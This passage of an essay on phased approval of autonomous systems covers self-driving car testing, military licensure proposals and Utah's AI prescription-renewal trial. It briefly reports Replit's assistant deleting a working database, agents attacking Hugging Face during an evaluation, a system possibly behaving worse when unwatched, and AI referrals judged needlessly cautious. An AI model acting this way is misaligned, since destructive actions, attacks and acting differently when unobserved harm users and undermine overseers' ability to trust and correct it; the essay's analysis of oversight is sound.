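of a crash. Suppose that on real roads another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles, and the car being tested crashes one time in ten when this happens. It would crash once in 100,000 miles. If the simulator makes the cut-ins 1,000 times more common, the car will crash about ten times in 1,000 miles. Each crash counts as a thousandth, so the estimate is again one crash in 100,000 miles, after a hundredth of the driving.

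Based on about 3,500 laps, Autoware was estimated to crash once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, roughly a thousandth as often. The laps also exposed faults that fixed scenarios could easily miss. At one small roundabout, the software froze if another car edged in at a particular position, a fault the developers fixed after the researchers reported it. The software also tended to keep going when it had the right of way until an aggressive driver was already in its path. It crashed repeatedly, though an examiner who marked by the traffic code might have passed it.

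The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not be as good as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its results can't be used to judge those systems. The correction also works only for situations that the simulator includes, and only if their frequencies are estimated well. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. This is some evidence that the simulator represents common crashes accurately, but not that it does so for rare events such as floods.

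### Approval in phases, as for a new drug

Car regulators usually set performance standards, such as how quickly a car must stop. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that these standards rely on somebody else to judge the situation. For example, a driver decides that the road suits a steady speed before setting the cruise control. A self-driving car has to make that judgement itself, and London and Danks doubt that anyone could write a conventional standard for judging situations. They think the cars are more like new drugs, which work in some circumstances and not in others, for reasons that nobody fully understands at first.

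They propose three phases of testing:

1. In early-phase testing, developers use simulation and closed tracks to find out where the car fails.
2. In transitional testing, they drive it on real roads under close monitoring, beginning in ideal conditions and adding difficulties deliberately.
3. In confirmatory testing, they measure how reliable it is in ordinary use, at first with trained engineers supervising.

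Under London and Danks's plan, monitoring continues after approval, as it does for drugs. They consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative", because it doesn't show which situations the car encountered. A regulator following the plan would want fewer miles, driven in a wider variety of situations.

The approval would cover a combination of hardware, software and assumptions about where the car will work. London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots. If the company wants to send the same truck to any address in the city, it needs new evidence, even if the code hasn't changed. Waymo's cars likewise needed separate evidence for freeways, as the 2026 recall over closed lanes showed.

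The American military has considered a similar scheme. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes licensing a system for particular missions in particular environments. For each requirement, the developer would make a claim, such as that a drone will not hit obstacles, then present evidence and explain how it supports the claim. The evidence could include mathematical proofs, test results and the system's record in similar conditions.

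The main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, which matters most near trees and buildings. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences might allow strong winds or obstacles, but not both. Only the last would allow the two together, and success with each separately would not be enough to earn it. If ten conditions could each be easy or hard, there would be 1,024 combinations, and running 3,000 failure-free trials of each would take about three million in total. Someone therefore has to decide which conditions are likely to interact.

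Tate and colleagues also warn that a test can stop being independent. Engineers on the Boeing 787 built a check for misaligned data into the aircraft's software so that the software could correct the problem itself. Nobody monitored the check after that, and the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

### Certifying software or licensing an operator

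London and Danks observe that a self-driving car would need approval as both a vehicle and a driver. Regulators approve vehicles that meet a specification in defined conditions, but they license drivers on the assumption that someone who manages a simple course can also manage conditions nobody has defined. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, described the same confusion in medicine when he spoke of "devices — maybe you could call them devices — that are purporting to practice medicine" in the Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

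Testers can copy a system, reset it and run it a million times, which favours treating it as software. The danger of a fault that every copy shares also favours this, as Lohn argued. The reason to treat it as an operator is that its work may be too varied for any specification to cover. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for AI tools that increasingly work like clinicians. He argues that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

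The word "licence" can mislead examiners if it encourages them to assume that a system that passes has the judgement and motives of a person who passes. An authority can avoid this by certifying the software and holding its developer responsible. It can still borrow the features of an operator's licence that are useful whether or not the holder resembles a person, such as a list of permitted tasks and places, a record of violations and the threat of suspension.

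California has moved in this direction. In 2025, two police officers in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn, but left because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to New Mobility News' *No driver, no excuse*. In most cases the state's motor vehicle department decides what the company must do, although the article calls the notices fines. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions or a ban.

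An authority can also learn from these notices about problems that don't appear in crash figures. Federal investigators documented at least 24 incidents in Austin in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. A car that does this usually hits nobody, just as a space shuttle with a damaged seal usually returned safely.

California also requires up to 500,000 miles of testing, depending on the vehicle's weight, some of it without a driver. Average human drivers would have about one police-reported crash in 500,000 miles, so a test without crashes would not show that the cars are as safe as these drivers. A car with Autoware's simulated crash rate would crash about 1,500 times in the same distance. An early stage can therefore rule out a very unsafe system, although it takes much more testing to confirm that a system is safe.

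### Utah's prescription trial

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions in a trial that the state has divided into stages. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to do this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

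The system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions for up to 90 days at a time. Patients answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and the system must refer complicated cases to a doctor. It may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system is permitted to renew 190 medicines, for $4 per renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases.

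| Phase | Doctors' part in renewals |
|---|---|
| One | Approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Review renewals soon after the system issues them |
| Three | Review a random sample |

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. For every 100 requests, that is six or seven renewals that a doctor would not yet have approved and about nine unnecessary referrals. If the system performed no better in Phase Three, most of those six or seven renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

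The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

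Before the trial, Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure and the 91% show why a company's results on one task should not excuse it from supervision on another. They aren't evidence of a decline, because they measure different work in different ways.

The doctors' reviews give only limited evidence that the system is safe. In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Even if all 250 were safe, the true rate of dangerous renewals could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 in the next 10,000. The state's April letter requires "consistent safety" before each move to the next stage but gives no number. The doctors also judge each case from the information the AI system has gathered, so if the system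 fails to ask about a symptom, the doctor may miss it too.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board said nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who renew without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Department of Commerce refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason to continue Phase One, but it does not apply to Phase Three, in which a doctor does not review every decision.

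### Whether wider use follows proven reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant trust in stages even without a licensing scheme. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They predict that adoption in risky work will stay slow, and wrote that they had not yet seen rapid adoption there.

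Waymo's history is a good example of granting trust in stages, since its cars operated in a few places for years before expanding to others. Utah's trial is a fairly good example, because it began with routine prescription renewals and a doctor checked each one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is another example.

The first Epic sepsis model looked accurate in the company's tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so the model was partly flagging cases that doctors had already suspected. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why cautious organisations avoid complex models, but it also shows that hospitals used this one for serious work before anyone had established that it was reliable.

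AI agents fit the prediction least well. A user gave Replit's assistant access to a working database, which it then deleted, and no regulator or insurer had to approve that access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, which was supposed to be the safe stage. Wider use tends to follow proven reliability where someone can block the next step, such as a regulator, an insurer or a hospital's safety committee. This pattern is much less dependable where a user can grant full access in a few seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that society must regulate new risky uses as they appear, so their view is better as advice than as a forecast.

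### Updates and old evidence

Critics object that developers change AI systems too often for evidence to build up. If an agent completes 100 tasks a day and its developer updates it every 30 days, each version completes 3,000 tasks. Even a perfect record for one version then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of just one in 1,000 tasks. Five years without a failure across all versions would support a bound of about one in 61,000, but only if the updates had changed nothing important.

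Tate and colleagues acknowledge that a design change can undermine the arguments behind an existing licence, so developers face a "double effort" of making the change and re-licensing the system. Developers usually repeat earlier tests on the new version, concentrating on whatever the change might have affected. But in 2016 researchers had no good theory for combining evidence about separate parts of a system. Tate and colleagues recommend retesting systems that keep learning in use, either at intervals or whenever monitoring detects unexpected behaviour. If a system gets worse, its operators may be able to restore the originally licensed version.

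London and Danks would require a fresh evaluation after any change, including a new area of operation. Applied strictly, this rule could delay urgent repairs. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo tightened its weather limits on the same day, and it should not have had to wait for months of trials. An authority could let developers narrow a system's permission immediately but require evidence before they widen it. It could also let an ordinary update run on a small part of the fleet first, so a new fault does not reach every copy at once.

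### Pressure to shorten the stages

A company earns more when its system needs less supervision. In January, when the trial had barely begun, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company was already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

Regulators can have mixed aims too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's objectives. Under the 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic supplies the monthly figures on how often doctors agree with its system. The office's director can approve changes to the safety plan in writing after consulting the state's licensing division, which makes it easy to add a safeguard but also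 to relax one. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without facing the scrutiny it faced at first.

Utah has shown little sign of haste so far. The trial was still in Phase One after about three months, and the office later said that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. But the pressure to move faster will grow as the 12 months run out. The state could resist that pressure better if it published in advance the results required for each phase and had someone outside the company choose the cases for review.

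London and Danks want a regulator that can demand all of a developer's test data and keep a product off the market. They admit that this would slow some development and that the industry might come to dominate its regulator. They also argue that careful companies would benefit, since accidents with a cheap, unreliable car could make people distrust all self-driving cars.

### The step to unsupervised work

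The last stage can remove a protection that all the earlier ones had. In Phase One, a mistake by Doctronic's system reaches a patient only if a doctor also misses it. In Phase Three, most renewals go out without a doctor checking them. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors check one in 20, they would see a dangerous one only about once in 20,000 renewals. By then, about 20 dangerous ones would have gone out.

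Smaller steps can reduce this problem. Doctors could check half of the renewals, then a quarter, then a tenth, and return to checking all of them if the results got worse. If the system cannot tell which renewals a doctor will check, the checked decisions are a fair sample of the rest, even if the system would behave worse if it knew that no doctor would check. Results from an earlier stage do not provide this assurance if the system knew then that a doctor was checking everything.

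London and Danks also discuss the objection that pedestrians near self-driving cars never agreed to take part in the experiment. They consider the concern legitimate, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that an authority able to stop the experiment is better than none. Utah can give its patients more choice than pedestrians have. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI system before the system considers their request, and they can ask for a doctor instead.

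Granting trust in smaller steps does not help when a new permission itself creates the danger, as when Bob, the mock dictator of a town, is given a real country to rule. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They also rely on people keeping control of consequential decisions. In the most dangerous work, that would mean never moving to the last stage. For example, an authority could let a system advise the operators of a power grid for years and still refuse to let it act without them.
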